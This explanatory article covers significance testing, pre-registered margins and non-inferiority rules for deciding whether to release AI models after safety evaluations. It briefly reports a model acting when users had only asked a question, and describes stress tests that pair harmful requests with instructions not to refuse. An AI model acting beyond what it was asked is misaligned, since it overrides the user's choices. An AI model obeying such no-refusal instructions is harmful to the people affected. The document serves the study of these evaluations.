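# Practical and Statistical Significance in AI Safety Evaluation: Margins Fixed in Advance and the Inconclusive Verdict

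## Why a detectable difference does not settle a release decision

A difference between two AI models on safety tests is statistically significant if chance would be unlikely to produce it between equally safe models. It is practically significant if it is large enough to change a decision, such as which of the two models to release. Medicine has long made this distinction. It matters for AI because developers replace their models every few months and usually run the same safety tests on the candidate and the current model before each release.

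One common test gives a model hundreds or thousands of requests it ought to refuse, such as requests for help with fraud. Human or automated graders mark each answer as harmful or harmless, and the share of harmful answers is the model's harmful-compliance rate. Evaluators give the difference between two such rates in percentage points (pp), so a rise from 2% to 3% is 1 pp, even though the rate has grown by half. The two rates are almost never equal, so someone has to decide whether the difference is a reason to withhold the candidate model from release.

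Published safety reports often give only part of what a release decision needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessors on nine categories of disallowed content and states that for most categories the regressions "are not statistically significant". In the extremism category, the share of acceptable answers fell from 1.000 to 0.925. The table gives no sample sizes, so a reader cannot tell whether this fall of 7.5 percentage points is noise from a small test or one of the statistically significant exceptions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same wording about a regression on hateful content in its image tests. Anthropic's account of Claude Sonnet 5 reports "a few minor regressions", which is a judgement of size, alongside improvements on most alignment measures.

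### The terms

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may refute. Here the null hypothesis is that the two models have the same true harmful-compliance rate, the rate they would show over an endless supply of similar requests. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) follow this convention in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, but remark that the 5% has no deeper meaning. At this threshold, about one in twenty comparisons between equally safe models will produce a false alarm. A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, and it grows with the number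 of requests.

A p-value is not the probability that the models are equally safe, and it does not measure how far apart they are. The effect size is the size of the difference, here in percentage points. A confidence interval reflects both size and uncertainty by giving the range of true differences compatible with the data at a stated error rate. The procedure that produces a 95% interval captures the true difference in about 95 of 100 repetitions. If a 95% interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

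An interval still has to be compared with a margin, which is the smallest worsening in a safety measure that would change the decision. Evaluators state the margin before they see the data, and they usually safeguard this through pre-registration, which means filing a dated, unalterable record of the hypotheses, margin, sample size and decision rule. Without such a record, they could choose the margin after seeing the results to get the verdict they wanted.

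### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer gives the same 10,000 harmful requests to its current model and to a candidate. The current model gives harmful responses to 200 of them (2.0%) and the candidate to 260 (2.6%), a difference of 0.6 percentage points. These rates are realistic in size. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 gives harmless-response rates of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for that model and 97.27% (± 0.43%) for its predecessor, which correspond to harmful-response rates of 1.24% and 2.73%.

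Since both models answered the same requests, the developer can compare their answers request by request, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Both models gave a harmful answer to 150 requests and a safe answer to 9,690. Only the candidate gave a harmful answer to another 110, and only the current model did so on the remaining 50. All the evidence for a difference comes from the 160 requests on which the two models' outcomes differed.

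Some changes would occur even if the candidate were no worse. Kübler and colleagues point out that the same model can answer differently depending on the hardware, or on which other requests the machine is processing, even with random sampling switched off. But if the two models are equally safe, a changed prompt is as likely to have turned safe as harmful, so the 160 changed prompts behave like 160 tosses of a fair coin. We would expect 80 to have turned harmful, with a standard deviation of √160 / 2, or about 6.3. The actual count is 110, which is 30 too many, or 4.7 standard deviations. This number of standard deviations is the z of McNemar's test, published in 1947. (McNemar's own statistic is z squared, which equals the squared gap between the two counts divided by their sum, or 60² / 160 = 22.5.) Chance alone would produce a z this far from zero about twice in a million comparisons.

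The same calculation works in percentage points, the form a margin requires. Each prompt scores +1 if it turned harmful, −1 if it turned safe and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is the difference between the two rates, 0.6 pp. Under the null hypothesis, the variance of a single score equals the share of changed prompts, here 1.6%, so the standard error of the average (its typical chance error) is √(0.016 / 10,000), or about 0.126 pp. Dividing 0.6 by 0.126 gives 4.7 again. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.35 to 0.85 pp.

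The 9,840 prompts whose outcome did not change contribute nothing to z. Kübler and colleagues show algebraically that deleting unchanged items does not alter the ratio of the difference to its standard error. In the example, the difference becomes 60 out of 160 prompts, or 37.5 pp, the standard error rises to 7.9 pp, and the ratio is still 4.7. They therefore recommend that test sets used only to detect degradation leave out items that are unlikely to change. They add that those items do matter for interpreting the actual rates. This qualification is important for a release decision because the 160 changed prompts are enough to establish that the candidate is worse, but not that it is worse by 0.6 pp rather than 6 or 37.5, which also requires knowing that there were 10,000 prompts.

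An evaluator who treated the two rates as coming from separate sets of requests would compute a standard error of 0.21 pp and a z of only 2.8. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a scanned-document dataset used to test classifiers, rejects such an unpaired test for its own paired data as "both invalid and less powerful". A reader cannot work out the paired standard error from two rates with separate error margins, as in Anthropic's table, without also knowing how many answers changed in each direction.

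### The same rates on a smaller test

Now suppose the developer could run only 1,000 requests and the results stayed in proportion. The current model gives 20 harmful answers and the candidate gives 26. Eleven prompts that got safe answers from the current model get harmful ones from the candidate, and five change the other way.

| | 10,000 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, current model | 200 (2.0%) | 20 (2.0%) |
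| Harmful answers, candidate | 260 (2.6%) | 26 (2.6%) |
| Turned harmful / turned safe | 110 / 50 | 11 / 5 |
| Difference | 0.6 pp | 0.6 pp |
| Paired standard error | 0.126 pp | 0.40 pp |
| McNemar's z | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| p-value (two-sided) | about 0.000002 | about 0.13 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.35 to 0.85 pp | −0.18 to 1.38 pp |

If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, one would expect 8 of the 16 changed prompts to turn harmful, with a standard deviation of 2, so 11 is well within the range of luck. The approximation behind z is rough with counts this small. The exact coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.21. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction that subtracts 1 from the gap between the two counts, which lowers z here from 1.5 to 1.25. The result is not significant under any of these calculations.

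The estimated worsening is 0.6 pp in both columns, but the interval widths differ. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so ten times as many prompts make the interval about three times narrower. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* contains a real example. Its paired comparisons resolve differences to about ± 0.35 pp on a test set of 38,377 documents, but only to between ± 1.2 and ± 2.4 pp on one of 1,001 documents.

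A large enough test makes trivial differences statistically significant. With a million prompts and the same share of changed answers, a rise in the harmful rate from 2.00% to 2.03% would pass the 5% threshold. For this reason, Ortin (2026) warns in *SafeLLM4SE*, a methodology for evaluating language models in software engineering, against reading significance as practical importance. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon compare language models with versions altered to run more efficiently, and their tests can attribute an accuracy loss of 0.3% to real degradation. They also argue that Dutta and colleagues (2024), who described accuracy differences of 0 to 2% as negligible, chose an arbitrary range and ignored estimation error. The criticism is fair as far as it goes, since a margin with no reason behind it is worth little, but showing that a 0.3% loss is real does not show that it matters.

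Small tests err in the other direction by missing real regressions, which is probably more dangerous for safety. In a 200-prompt test, the current model might give 4 harmful answers and the candidate 8, with five answers changing from safe to harmful and one from harmful to safe. The harmful-compliance rate has doubled, but the exact p-value is about 0.22. If the candidate really is worse by 0.6 pp, the 1,000-prompt test above would give a significant result only about a third of the time. A finding of "no significant regression" from such a test mostly reflects how few prompts it used.

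Comparing p-values also doesn't show which effect is larger. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates McNemar's test with an example in which a new method fixes eight of 20 problems and breaks one. The gain is 35 percentage points, nearly sixty times the difference in the running example, yet the exact p-value is about 0.04.

### Two things called "inconclusive"

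Suppose that before the test the developer set a margin of 1 pp, the largest worsening it would accept. In the 10,000-prompt test, the interval runs from 0.35 to 0.85 pp. It excludes zero and lies entirely below 1 pp, so the candidate is less safe than the current model, but by less than the margin. In the 1,000-prompt test, the interval runs from −0.18 to 1.38 pp. The candidate may be slightly safer than the current model or worse by more than the margin, so this test is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

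People call both cases "inconclusive", although they have little in common. More prompts would help in the 1,000-prompt test, because a narrower interval could fall entirely on one side of the margin. The 10,000-prompt test already has enough data to settle the question about size, and more prompts would most likely confirm the answer. Statistical significance does not distinguish the two cases either. If the margin had been 0.5 pp, the interval from 0.35 to 0.85 pp would have contained it, and the result would have been undecided despite being highly significant.

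In medicine, "inconclusive" usually means that an estimate is imprecise. In *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, Tanboga (2026) uses the word only for a non-significant result whose interval is too wide to rule out an effect that matters to patients. The guide's decision algorithm has three branches for significant results, but none fits an interval that excludes zero and lies entirely within the margin. Ortin likewise does not call a result "conclusive" when its interval is compatible with both a meaningful advantage and no meaningful difference.

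*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools), contains both uses. Its rule for a single agent compares the interval for the pass rate with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 85% and an agent passes 45 of 50 runs, the interval is roughly 79% to 96%, and the verdict is inconclusive only because the estimate is too imprecise. At the same pass rate over 200 runs, the lower end of the interval rises just above 85% and the agent passes.

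The framework uses a different rule to compare a new version with an old one. The rule returns "fail" if the drop is both significant and at least as large as a minimum size, "pass" if the drop is not significant and the test had enough power, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In the running example, with a minimum size of 1 pp, the 10,000-prompt test is inconclusive because the drop is significant but too small. The 1,000-prompt test is inconclusive because the drop is not significant and the test has too little power. By the framework's own formula, which treats the two samples as independent, this test would detect a true drop of 1 pp only about 42% of the time. A release manager who saw only the verdict could not tell whether the test had measured a small harm well or had been too weak to measure the harm.

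### Where the method comes from

The remedy of fixing a margin and comparing the interval with it comes from drug regulation. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it in much the same way as the original. A non-significant difference is poor evidence of that, since a careless or tiny trial can easily produce one. Statisticians therefore reversed the null hypothesis. They assume that the two drugs differ by at least the margin and try to reject that assumption, in practice with two one-sided tests. A successful trial establishes equivalence, meaning that the drugs differ by less than the margin in either direction. A non-inferiority trial tests only one direction, to show that a new treatment, perhaps a cheaper or gentler one, is not worse than the existing one by as much as the margin.

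Medical researchers had good reason to want such methods. Tanboga cites a 1978 study by Freiman and colleagues, who re-examined 71 trials with "negative" results and found that only 6% had at least 90% power to detect a 25% improvement. In 1995 Altman and Bland put the lesson in the words people still repeat, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Companies that run online experiments, in which randomly chosen users see a new version of a product while others keep the old one, later adopted similar rules for launches. A new feature has to improve its target measure without worsening certain others by more than a tolerated amount.

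Model evaluation has adopted these methods only recently, and some of the medical vocabulary remains. *AgentAssay*, for example, calls its minimum drop the smallest "clinically significant" effect. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies the full procedure to model safety. It measures how safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that organises its reasoning and tool use, and it pre-registered a margin of 2 pp in either direction. With a scaffold called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, safety fell by an amount whose 90% interval runs from 0.30 to 1.19 pp. The fall was statistically significant (p = 0.017 after correction for the number of hypotheses), but it was also equivalent to no change within the margin. This is a real example of the 10,000-prompt case. The verdict depends heavily on the margin, since the same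 interval would have been inconclusive against a margin of 1 pp.

Developers already release models that they have found to be worse than their predecessors in some respects. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI took the beginnings of real internal coding sessions, had the new model and its predecessor continue them, and used an automated monitor to grade the continuations. Some kinds of misbehaviour were significantly more frequent with the new model, including acting when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of the misbehaviour was of low severity, and the rate at the second-highest severity level was 0.01% for both models. OpenAI released the new model. That decision may well have been right, but it required a judgement about size and severity that a significance test could not have replaced.

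A developer could make such judgements by one of four competing rules. The first is to ship the candidate once the data rule out a worsening as large as the margin, even if a smaller worsening is certain. The second is to block it only if the worsening is both statistically significant and at least as large as the margin. *AgentAssay* uses this condition for "fail". A third, more cautious rule is to keep the current model whenever the test detects harm or cannot exclude it. This is in the spirit of OpenAI's "precautionary approach" to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI took without "definitive evidence" that the model had dangerous biological capability. The fourth is to stop letting the test decide and choose whichever action has the lower expected loss, given the probability of each size of harm and the consequences of shipping or waiting.

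## The case for shipping once harm beyond the margin is ruled out

A developer who follows the non-inferiority rule accepts a small loss of safety because a new model usually has advantages, such as better answers or lower running costs. If the developer accepted no loss on any safety measure, it would release very few models, because at least one of the dozens of measures nearly always gets slightly worse.

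### Who has to prove what

The main argument for the rule is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the two models are equally safe, which favours a developer who tests little. In the 200-prompt test described earlier, the harmful-compliance rate doubled, yet the developer could truthfully have reported "no significant regression".

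A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the candidate is worse by at least the margin, and the developer needs data to reject it. A small test produces a wide interval that usually cannot exclude the margin, so a developer who wants to ship has to pay for more prompts. Supporters of the rule think the developer should bear this cost because the developer claims the candidate is safe enough and gains from releasing it.

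A large enough test will find a statistically significant difference between almost any two models. If every significant worsening blocked a release, a developer with a slightly worse candidate could improve its chances of shipping by using fewer prompts. Under the non-inferiority rule, using more prompts makes the correct verdict more likely, whether that is to ship or not.

Supporters also appeal to consistency. The margin is by definition the smallest worsening that would change the decision. Suppose a developer sets it at 1 pp, finds a worsening of between 0.4 and 0.8 pp, and then refuses to ship because the worsening is certain. That developer has in effect switched to a smaller margin after seeing the data. A smaller margin may well have been right, but the developer should have adopted it before the test.

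The case for shipping depends on the margin being sensible. If the margin is wide enough, a developer can show non-inferiority for a candidate that most people would call unsafe, and the statistics will not reveal the problem.

### The two one-sided tests

In 1987, Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, described the standard procedure for comparing generic drugs with the originals. The psychologist Daniël Lakens published a primer on it for researchers in his field in 2017. The procedure tests for equivalence using two one-sided tests, one of which is a test for non-inferiority.

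Let Δ be the true difference between the candidate's harmful-compliance rate and the current model's, so that a positive Δ means the candidate is worse. Let d be the observed difference, SE its standard error and m the margin. The models are equivalent if Δ lies between −m and m. The null hypothesis is that it lies outside this range, which can happen in two ways:

- Δ ≥ m, so the candidate is worse by at least the margin.
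- Δ ≤ −m, so the candidate is better by at least the margin.

The evaluator tests each possibility separately at the 5% level. For the first, suppose Δ were exactly m, the mildest worsening that should still stop a release. The observed difference d would vary around m, and it would fall more than 1.645 standard errors below m in only 5% of tests. The evaluator therefore rejects the first possibility if d + 1.645 SE < m. By the same reasoning with the signs reversed, the evaluator rejects the second if d − 1.645 SE > −m.

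Both inequalities hold exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval, from d − 1.645 SE to d + 1.645 SE, lies between −m and m. A normally distributed estimate is too high by more than 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, and too low by that much another 5%, so checking both ends of the interval is equivalent to running two tests at 5%. A 95% interval would match two tests at 2.5%.

The risk of a false claim of equivalence is still at most 5% with two tests. The true difference cannot be both above m and below −m, so at most one of the two rejections can be a mistake.

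A release decision needs only the first test. A candidate much safer than the current model would fail a test of equivalence, but that is no reason to withhold it. In the running example, d is 0.6 pp and SE is 0.126 pp. With a margin of 1 pp, d is (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.126 ≈ 3.2 standard errors below the margin, which gives a p-value of about 0.0008. The 90% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.81 pp, entirely below 1 pp, so both methods rule out harm beyond the margin.

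### From the interval to a verdict

Under the rule, the developer ships the candidate if the upper bound of the 90% interval is below the margin and does not ship it if the lower bound is above the margin. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

The condition for not shipping is also a one-sided test, of the assumption that the candidate is worse by no more than the margin. If the candidate is worse by the margin or more, the developer will therefore ship it at most 5% of the time, and if it is worse by no more than the margin, the developer will reject it at most 5% of the time.

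An interval can take six positions relative to zero and the margin, which is 1 pp in the table. The interval from 0.39 to 0.81 pp comes from the 10,000-prompt test, and the one from −0.06 to 1.26 pp comes from the 1,000-prompt test. The other four are made up.

| Position of the 90% interval | Example (pp) | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely below zero | −0.9 to −0.2 | The candidate is safer | Ship |
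| Contains zero, ends below the margin | −0.3 to 0.5 | No difference detected, and a worsening of 1 pp ruled out | Ship |
| Entirely between zero and the margin | 0.39 to 0.81 | Real but below the margin | Ship |
| Starts above zero, contains the margin | 0.4 to 1.4 | The candidate is worse, but it is undecided for lack of precision whether by 1 pp | Inconclusive |
| Contains both zero and the margin | −0.06 to 1.26 | Undecided for lack of precision | Inconclusive |
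| Entirely above the margin | 1.2 to 1.9 | Worse by more than the margin | Do not ship |

The verdict does not depend on whether the interval contains zero. Two of the intervals that lead to shipping differ only in that respect, and so do the two inconclusive ones. "Inconclusive" here always means that the test was too imprecise, so it never applies to a worsening that is real but smaller than the margin. By contrast, *AgentAssay*'s rule for comparing versions classified the 10,000-prompt result as inconclusive.

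The same data lead to different verdicts under different margins:

| Margin | 10,000 prompts (0.39 to 0.81 pp) | 1,000 prompts (−0.06 to 1.26 pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 pp | Ship | Inconclusive |
| 0.5 pp | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 0.3 pp | Do not ship | Inconclusive |

The observed worsening of 0.6 pp exceeds a margin of 0.5 pp by less than one standard error, which could easily be chance. It exceeds a margin of 0.3 pp by 2.4 standard errors, and the p-value for the hypothesis that the candidate is acceptable is then about 0.009.

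### How many prompts a verdict needs

The number of prompts follows from the same inequality. To ship, the developer needs d + 1.645 SE to be below m. If the models are equally safe, d will be less than 0.842 standard errors above zero in 80% of tests. The developer therefore has an 80% chance of success, or 80% power, if the margin is at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. In a paired comparison of equally safe models, the standard error is √(p / n), where p is the share of prompts whose outcome changes and n is the number of prompts. Solving for n gives the formula that Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses for comparing language models with cheaper, compressed versions of themselves:

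n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m² ≈ 6.18 × p / m²

In the running example, 1.6% of the prompts change. A margin of 1 pp then needs 6.18 × 0.016 / 0.01², or about 990 prompts. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts, so a margin of 0.5 pp needs about 3,960. An evaluator who treated the two models' answers as separate samples instead of pairs, with a harmful rate of 2%, would ask for about 2,420 prompts at the 1 pp margin.

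These numbers hold only if the two models are equally safe. If the candidate is truly worse by δ, the test must distinguish δ from the margin, so m − δ replaces m in the formula. (The variance also falls very slightly, from p to p − δ².) If the candidate is truly 0.6 pp worse and the margin is 1 pp, the developer needs about 6,170 prompts, more than six times as many as for equally safe models. If it is 0.9 pp worse, the developer needs about 98,000. Singh notes that the required number grows without bound as the true difference approaches the margin.

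This explains why the 1,000-prompt test failed. It was just large enough to show that an equally safe candidate was within 1 pp of the current model. If the candidate is actually worse by 0.6 pp, the test had only about a 26% chance of leading to release, compared with about 94% for the 10,000-prompt test. A developer who expects some worsening should choose the test size with that in mind, because assuming zero difference gives the smallest test that could be adequate.

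The formula is correct for a release decision, where only a worsening matters. It gives too small a sample when the aim is equivalence in both directions, which is how Singh uses it. Both one-sided tests then have to succeed, and each fails 20% of the time when the true difference is zero. The two failures cannot happen together in a test of this size, so the power is about 60%. Reaching 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the 990 prompts to about 1,370 and would raise Singh's figures by nearly 40%.

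The remaining input is p, the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and people have poor intuitions about it. Singh measured this share in 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was typically 14%, so showing equivalence within 2 pp takes 2,164 questions by the uncorrected formula. On GPQA, a much harder science test, it was typically 4.8%, so 749 questions are enough. The number of questions needed depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. A developer cannot know p before running the candidate and has to estimate it from a pilot or from earlier pairs of models.

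### When a test finds no difference

Claims about compressed models show how people argue when nobody requires a margin. Makers of these models often describe them as "near-lossless" or report "negligible degradation", usually because the average score changed by a fraction of a point. Singh used a preregistered protocol to audit 17 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendor documentation, and found 16 eligible. None of the 16 stated a margin before the results were known. Ten used only words, and the other six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score the compressed model retained.

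The audit does not show that the compressed models are bad, and Singh calls none of the claims false. Of the 11 claims that reported enough to be assessed, ten rested on at least as many items as the formula requires for a 2 pp margin. But a reader cannot check whether a loss is "negligible" unless someone has stated the largest loss that would count as negligible.

In the registration, Singh also commits not to treat a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence. One of the 1,707 comparisons shows why. A compressed model and its original had the same accuracy on 198 geography questions, but 34 answers had changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. But the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about −6.9 to 6.9 pp, because there were few questions and a third of the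 answers changed. With a margin of 2 pp, the result is inconclusive.

Most of the published comparisons are also inconclusive. In 1,398 of them, volunteers had compressed 2023-era models, and in the other 309 a single vendor had compressed more recent ones. Singh could neither establish equivalence within 2 percentage points nor detect a degradation in 69% of the first group and 78% of the second, even though the newer compressions changed far fewer answers.

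### A margin for harmful compliance

The same mistake is more serious when the measure is harmful compliance. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied a way to speed up mixture-of-experts models, which pass each piece of text through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Using fewer experts makes such a model faster. The researchers gave the original and accelerated versions the same 472 harmful requests, each with an instruction not to refuse, and had an automated judge label the answers.

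Using about two thirds of the usual experts raised harmful compliance by 18.4 pp on a model called Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 pp on OLMoE and 6.6 pp on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Scores on a standard knowledge test fell by less than 2 points, so an operator who checked only ability would have missed the problem. The researchers' remedy, SafeStart, uses all the experts while the model reads the request and writes the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer, and fewer after that. They called a change equivalent to zero if its 90% interval lay within 3 pp on either side. If we treat the accelerated model with SafeStart as the candidate and the original as the current model, the release rule gives these verdicts:

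| Model | Change, 472 requests (pp) | 90% interval (pp) | Verdict | Change, 889 new requests (pp) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | −0.6 | −2.55 to 1.23 | Ship | 0.6 | Ship |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.6 | −1.64 to 2.94 | Ship | 2.6 | Inconclusive |
| OLMoE | 1.3 | −0.60 to 3.23 | Inconclusive | 0.8 | Ship |

None of the changes on the 472 requests was statistically significant. An evaluator who took that as proof of safety would have passed all three models, even though the data for OLMoE are compatible with a worsening of more than 3 percentage points.

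The verdicts for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE swapped when the researchers tried 889 new requests. Chance strongly affects the verdict when an interval ends this close to the margin. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had passed the first test by 0.06 pp, less than the 0.21 pp that a single request out of 472 is worth. The width of its interval implies that roughly 9% of its answers changed label, and by the formula above the test would then have needed about 630 requests for 80% power even if SafeStart had no effect. In a harsher experiment with only half the experts, all three models passed on the original requests, although there is little reason to expect a deeper cut to be safer.

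The second set, of 889 requests, also deserves more weight because Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues fixed its whole analysis, including the margin, before generating any answers. For the first set, they disclose that they fixed the 3 pp margin only after the first two models had run. The more reliable finding is therefore the one from the second set, that SafeStart is non-inferior on two of the three models.

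A verdict also applies only to the kind of request tested. When the researchers sent the 472 requests to Qwen1.5-MoE without the instruction not to refuse, using fewer experts throughout produced a net change of zero in harmful compliance, with a 95% interval within about 2 pp either way. On that evidence, the configuration would have passed under the rule, even though it complied 18.4 pp more often with the instruction.

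### When the difference is real but below the margin

*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example, from outside safety, of a result whose statistical and practical significance differ. NOLLI is a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean. Before testing whether models solve the same kinds of puzzle equally well in both languages, the researchers set a margin of 10 percentage points in either direction. They took this margin from the benchmark's design, in which a puzzle type counts as easy, medium or hard if a reference model's accuracy falls within 10 percentage points of a target. A smaller difference between languages is below the resolution at which the benchmark measures difficulty.

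All 12 models that scored above a minimum level were equivalent in the two languages within this margin. For three puzzle types, the English and Korean versions used the same underlying puzzles, so the researchers also ran McNemar's test for paired data on 900 puzzles per model. It found significant differences for four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better in English by 4.8 pp, Qwen3.5-27B by 3.3 pp and Gemini 3.1 by 2.4 pp, while EXAONE-4.0 did better in Korean by 3.2 pp. All four were still equivalent within 10 pp, and Choi and colleagues describe them as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

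The evidence for equivalence is much stronger here than the evidence for a difference. The researchers corrected the 12 equivalence tests for multiple comparisons, and the largest p-value among the paired ones was 0.0025. They did not correct the McNemar tests, whose smallest p-value was 0.01, and none of the four differences would remain significant under the same correction. But the evidence for equivalence depends heavily on the margin. A 10 pp margin is reasonable for puzzles that a model solves about half the time, but for a model that answers 2% of harmful requests, it would permit a candidate that answers nearly 12%.

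SafeStart is an example from safety. It pooled the results for the three models and had a second automated judge grade the same answers. Under the first judge, harmful compliance rose by 0.4 pp, with a 90% interval from −0.6 to 1.6 pp. Under the second it rose by 1.5 pp, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.8 pp. The second judge's labels indicate that the method makes the models slightly less safe, while the first judge's are consistent with no effect. A rule based on statistical significance could therefore give opposite answers depending on the judge, but the non-inferiority rule gives "ship" under both. Pooling obscures the least reassuring result, a rise of 2.3 pp for DeepSeek-V2-Lite under the second judge.

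Such results are still uncommon, mainly because few tests are precise enough to produce them. Singh's counts imply that at most 11 of the 1,707 comparisons were both significantly different and equivalent within 2 pp. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found its small but real decline with a study designed for the purpose. A developer who runs ten thousand prompts before every release should expect such results far more often.

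### What the interval has to cover

A confidence interval accounts only for the sources of chance included in its standard error, which in the running example are the choice of prompts and random variation between runs. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues checked the variation between runs by comparing each of seven original models with itself on the same requests in a different order. In 84 such comparisons, the harmful-compliance rate moved by up to 2.75 pp, but only four of the changes were significant under McNemar's paired test. That is about the number expected at a 5% error rate, so the test handled this kind of noise well.

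The claim determines whether prompts are the right thing to count. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies a training method that rewards a model for writing programs that pass automated tests. These tests are often leaky, meaning they accept some wrong programs, and Zhang asked whether training on them makes a model worse at programming. One group of models trained with the original tests, about three per task, and another group trained with roughly a hundred per task. Everything else was the same, including the starting model, the 250 training tasks and the 400 training steps. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds, which set the chance elements of training.

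Zhang fixed a margin of 1.5 percentage points before collecting any data, including pilot data. The models trained with the leaky tests solved 0.20 percentage points fewer of the 292 new tasks than the other models did, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The one-sided upper bound was 0.75 points, half the margin. This bound stayed below 1.1 points under six methods of calculation, and two other model families also passed the non-inferiority test. The leaky tests were therefore non-inferior under the release rule.

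Each model answered every task eight times, so the five seeds produced more than 11,000 answers per group. Zhang treats the seed as the unit of evidence because the claim is about a training method, and only five pairs of training runs bear on it. Thousands of answers from one run would measure that run precisely but show little about how another run would turn out. Singh found that this kind of variation can be large when comparing two methods of compressing the same model. Both methods adjust the compressed model using a small sample of text, and drawing a different sample moved the difference between them from 2.2 points in favour of one to 2.3 points in favour of the other.

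A developer deciding about one finished model can usually use the number of prompts as the sample size, since users will get that exact model. If the developer retrains or recompresses the model after the test, or wants to approve a procedure for future models, an interval based on prompts alone will be too narrow.

Zhang cautions that the result does not establish that the leaky tests do no harm, or that longer training and larger models would be unaffected. The result is also an average across tasks, and the gap was larger on some than on others. It was 1.60 points (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82) on the 47 new tasks whose original tests had been found leaky in a check before training, and 0.03 points on 81 tasks without detected leaks. Zhang made this split after seeing the data, five tasks account for 60% of the gap, and it did not clearly appear in the other model families, so it may be a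 fluke. If it is real, the average passed the rule well inside the margin even though the gap on the tasks most exposed to leaky tests was near the margin or beyond it.

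## The case for blocking only differences that are both detectable and large

A team that maintains an AI agent may change its prompt, tools or underlying model several times a week, and must retest it after each change. If the team stopped for every statistically significant drop in performance, false alarms would take up much of its time. With 50 test scenarios and a 5% significance threshold for each, an unchanged agent would trigger at least one false alarm in 92% of test rounds. Larger tests would not make these false alarms rarer, and they would also detect real drops too small to matter.

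The two-condition rule blocks a change only if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum fixed in advance. The first condition is meant to screen out noise, and the second to screen out drops too small to matter. *AgentAssay* takes this requirement from Arcuri and Briand, whose guide to statistical tests in software engineering emphasises effect sizes alongside p-values.

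In small tests, the size condition also screens out noise. Suppose an unchanged agent passes 90% of its runs, the team runs each version 100 times per scenario, and the minimum drop is 10 percentage points. Chance produces a significant drop about 5% of the time but a drop of 10 points or more only about 1% of the time. Over 50 scenarios, the size condition reduces the risk of at least one false alarm from 92% to about 40%. *AgentAssay* also requires smaller p-values when there are many scenarios, which lowers the risk to 5% or less.

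Supporters also make a practical argument for a third verdict. *AgentAssay* puts the price of one run of a complex agent at $5 to $15, so 50 scenarios with 100 runs each cost $25,000 to $75,000, which few teams can pay for every change. If a rule allowed only "pass" and "fail", a team with too few runs would have to decide without good evidence, and could block a sound change or approve a bad one. The framework's deployment gate blocks a change on "fail", releases it on "pass" if the tests covered enough of the agent's behaviour, and refers it to a person on "inconclusive".

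### AgentAssay's rule, line by line

The rule compares the pass rates of an old and a new version. In a safety test, a safe answer counts as a pass, so a rise of 0.6 pp in harmful compliance is a drop of 0.6 pp in the pass rate. The null hypothesis is that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the p-value comes from a standard test for two separate samples.

The team chooses three numbers: the significance level α, usually 5%; the acceptable risk β of missing a real drop, 10% in the paper's examples; and the minimum drop δ, which plays the part of the margin. The verdict is then:

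- "fail" if p is below α and the observed drop is at least δ;
- "pass" if p is α or higher and the test had a power of at least 1 − β;
- "inconclusive" in every other case.

"Inconclusive" covers both weak tests and statistically significant drops smaller than δ, but the paper's explanation fits only the weak tests. The paper describes "inconclusive" as the honest answer when there are too few runs to separate signal from noise, and explains it as "more evidence is needed".

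That description does fit the framework's other verdict, which compares the interval for a single version with a fixed threshold. In the earlier example, where an agent passes 90% of its runs against a threshold of 85%, the result is inconclusive after 100 runs but a pass after 200. More runs will eventually produce a pass or a fail unless the true pass rate is exactly 85%. In a comparison of two versions, more runs can instead turn a conclusive result into an inconclusive one.

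### Why a detected drop can never pass

With a minimum drop of 1 pp, the 10,000-prompt test is inconclusive under this rule, whereas the candidate would ship under the non-inferiority rule. The observed drop of 0.6 pp is too small for the candidate to fail, but it is statistically significant (one-sided p ≈ 0.002 in the framework's unpaired test), so the candidate cannot pass either.

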